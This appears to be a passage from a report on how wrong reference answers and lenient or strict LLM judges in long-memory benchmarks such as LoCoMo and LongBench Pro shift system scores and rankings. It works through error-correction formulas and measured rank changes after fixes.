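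*RealCompanion* at first mistakenly counted a question as defective if the auditing model assigned it to a different category, which gave a defect rate of 44.1 percent. But categories such as "preference" and "opinion" overlap, and competent people may choose differently between them. The paper therefore withdrew the figure and reported agreement on categories separately, with a kappa of 0.87.

A count of flagged items therefore needs a correction in both directions:

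faulty items ≈ flagged items × share of flags that are right / share of faults that the auditor finds

If 90 percent of penfieldlabs' 99 flags were right and the audit found 80 percent of the wrong answers, LoCoMo would have about 111 wrong answers. An auditor can estimate the share of flags that are right by having someone else reread a sample of them, and the share of wrong answers found by planting known errors.

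### When wrong answers change a ranking

The effect of wrong reference answers on a ranking depends on who benefits from them. In the simplest case they are random, meaning that they fall on easy and hard questions alike and have no connection with any tested system. Let *e* be the share of wrong reference answers, *a* a system's true accuracy, and *m* the chance that a wrong answer from the system happens to match a wrong key. Then

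expected score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*m*

and the expected gap between two systems is their true gap multiplied by 1 − *e* − *em*. With LoCoMo's error rate and no lucky matches, systems with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent would score 84.2 and 74.9 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.4, but the order stays the same. On yes-or-no questions, every wrong answer matches a wrong key, so the gap shrinks further, to 8.7 points.

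Random errors can still reverse a very close result. Suppose two systems differ on 154 of 1,540 questions, with system A right on 79 of them and system B right on 75. Random errors in 6.4 percent of the answer key would put B ahead about 8 percent of the time. But A's four-question lead means little even with a perfect key, because choosing another 1,540 questions of the same kind would typically change the lead by about 12 questions, while the random errors would typically change it by about 3. Penfield's *Proposal* reports that 56 percent of comparisons between systems within LoCoMo's question categories are indistinguishable from noise.

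Scoring also adds noise. When Chanhnourack had the same judge score 500 unchanged answers again, three verdicts changed and the total fell from 479 to 478, which was also the published score of a rival system.

Errors that a tested system shares with the model that wrote the key are more dangerous, because the system earns points for repeating them. In the following invented example, 6.4 percent of the reference answers are wrong and system A belongs to the drafting model's family:

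| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the key is right | 90% | 92% |
| Matches the key where it is wrong | 60% | 10% |
| Score | 88.1% | 86.7% |

B reads better but comes second. In general, A overtakes B when

*e* × (A's match rate − B's match rate) > (1 − *e*) × (B's accuracy − A's accuracy)

where the match rates apply to the wrong answers in the key and the accuracies to the right ones. If the match rates differ by 50 percentage points, shared errors can overturn a true lead of up to 3.4 points at LoCoMo's error rate, and up to 1.4 points at the 2.7 percent estimated for LongBench Pro. Since strong models often make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, the difference in match rates may be much smaller in practice.

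LongBench Pro's five drafting models come from five companies, which should spread out any advantage systems get on items drafted by their own model family. Systems from other companies could still be at a disadvantage. A builder can look for this by recording which model drafted each item. If a system does better on its own family's items than on the rest, and other systems show no such difference, the builder should recheck those items first. The pattern would not prove that the answer key is wrong, because a model might also write questions that suit its own strengths.

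Chen and colleagues estimate that the faults in their sample changed the overall score by 0.96 points out of 100. If a system had lost all credit on each of the eight faulty answers, the change would have been 2.7 points, so the average fault removed only about a third of the credit for its question. That is plausible when answers are lists, because one missing entry lowers the score without reducing it to zero.

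### Measured changes after correction

In the text-to-SQL study described at the start, correcting the benchmark's annotations changed the order of 16 systems. Yu and colleagues measured a smaller change on LoCoMo, though they corrected the judge's verdicts, not the reference answers. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had scored 3,768 answers from 12 methods. People disagreed with 294 of its verdicts, and in 293 of those it had rejected a correct answer. It was much too strict, whereas GPT-4o-mini had been too lenient with penfieldlabs' deliberately vague answers.

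| Method | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| NanoMemory | 68% | 72% |
| Search, top 20 messages | 67% | 74% |
| Search, top 50 messages | 66% | 74% |

NanoMemory uses a model to select the relevant parts of past conversations, while the other two methods pass on the messages that a search finds. NanoMemory led both before the correction but fell behind both afterwards, because the judge had wrongly rejected only 13 of its answers, compared with 20 and 25 for the search methods. Based on the rounded percentages, its lead of one to three questions over the top-20 search became a deficit of four to six. The answer key still contained the 19 wrong reference answers, and correcting them could reverse the order again.

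Correcting an answer that two systems both missed does not change their order. For example, giving credit for Chanhnourack's one plain error would raise the system with Claude Opus from 479 to 480 and the one with Grok from 476 to 477.

Changing the judge had more effect in the same study. Claude Opus led GPT-6.1 Sol by 479 to 474 with GPT-4o as judge, but trailed by 469 to 471 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge. Both judges put Opus four questions ahead on the 470 questions that have an answer in the text. The reversal came from the 30 questions that have no answer in the text, where GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's responses and Sonnet accepted only 20. Sonnet was harder on Opus even though both models come from the same company. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that builders should report results on unanswerable questions separately.

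Spencer found that scores on invented chat and email histories also depended on the judge. On nine-week histories, Spencer's own memory system scored higher than a model that read the entire history, but it scored lower when a judge from another model family graded the same answers. A larger effect appeared whichever judge was used. A memory that keeps a short, edited summary did better than a graph of facts at three weeks and worse at nine.

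Repairs can also raise the score of one kind of system and barely change the others. After *RealCompanion* reworded and replaced faulty questions, the share of relevant messages that a keyword search returned in its first five results rose from 35.6 to 48.0 percent. The shares for other methods, such as taking the most recent messages, changed by at most half a percentage point. The faulty questions used words that no longer appeared in the rewritten conversations, which lowered the score only for the method that depends on matching words.

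To measure such changes, a builder needs each system's answer to every question, because a total score doesn't show which points a correction would add or remove. Chanhnourack could compare Opus and Grok question by question, but not the rival that scored 478, because its individual results were not available.
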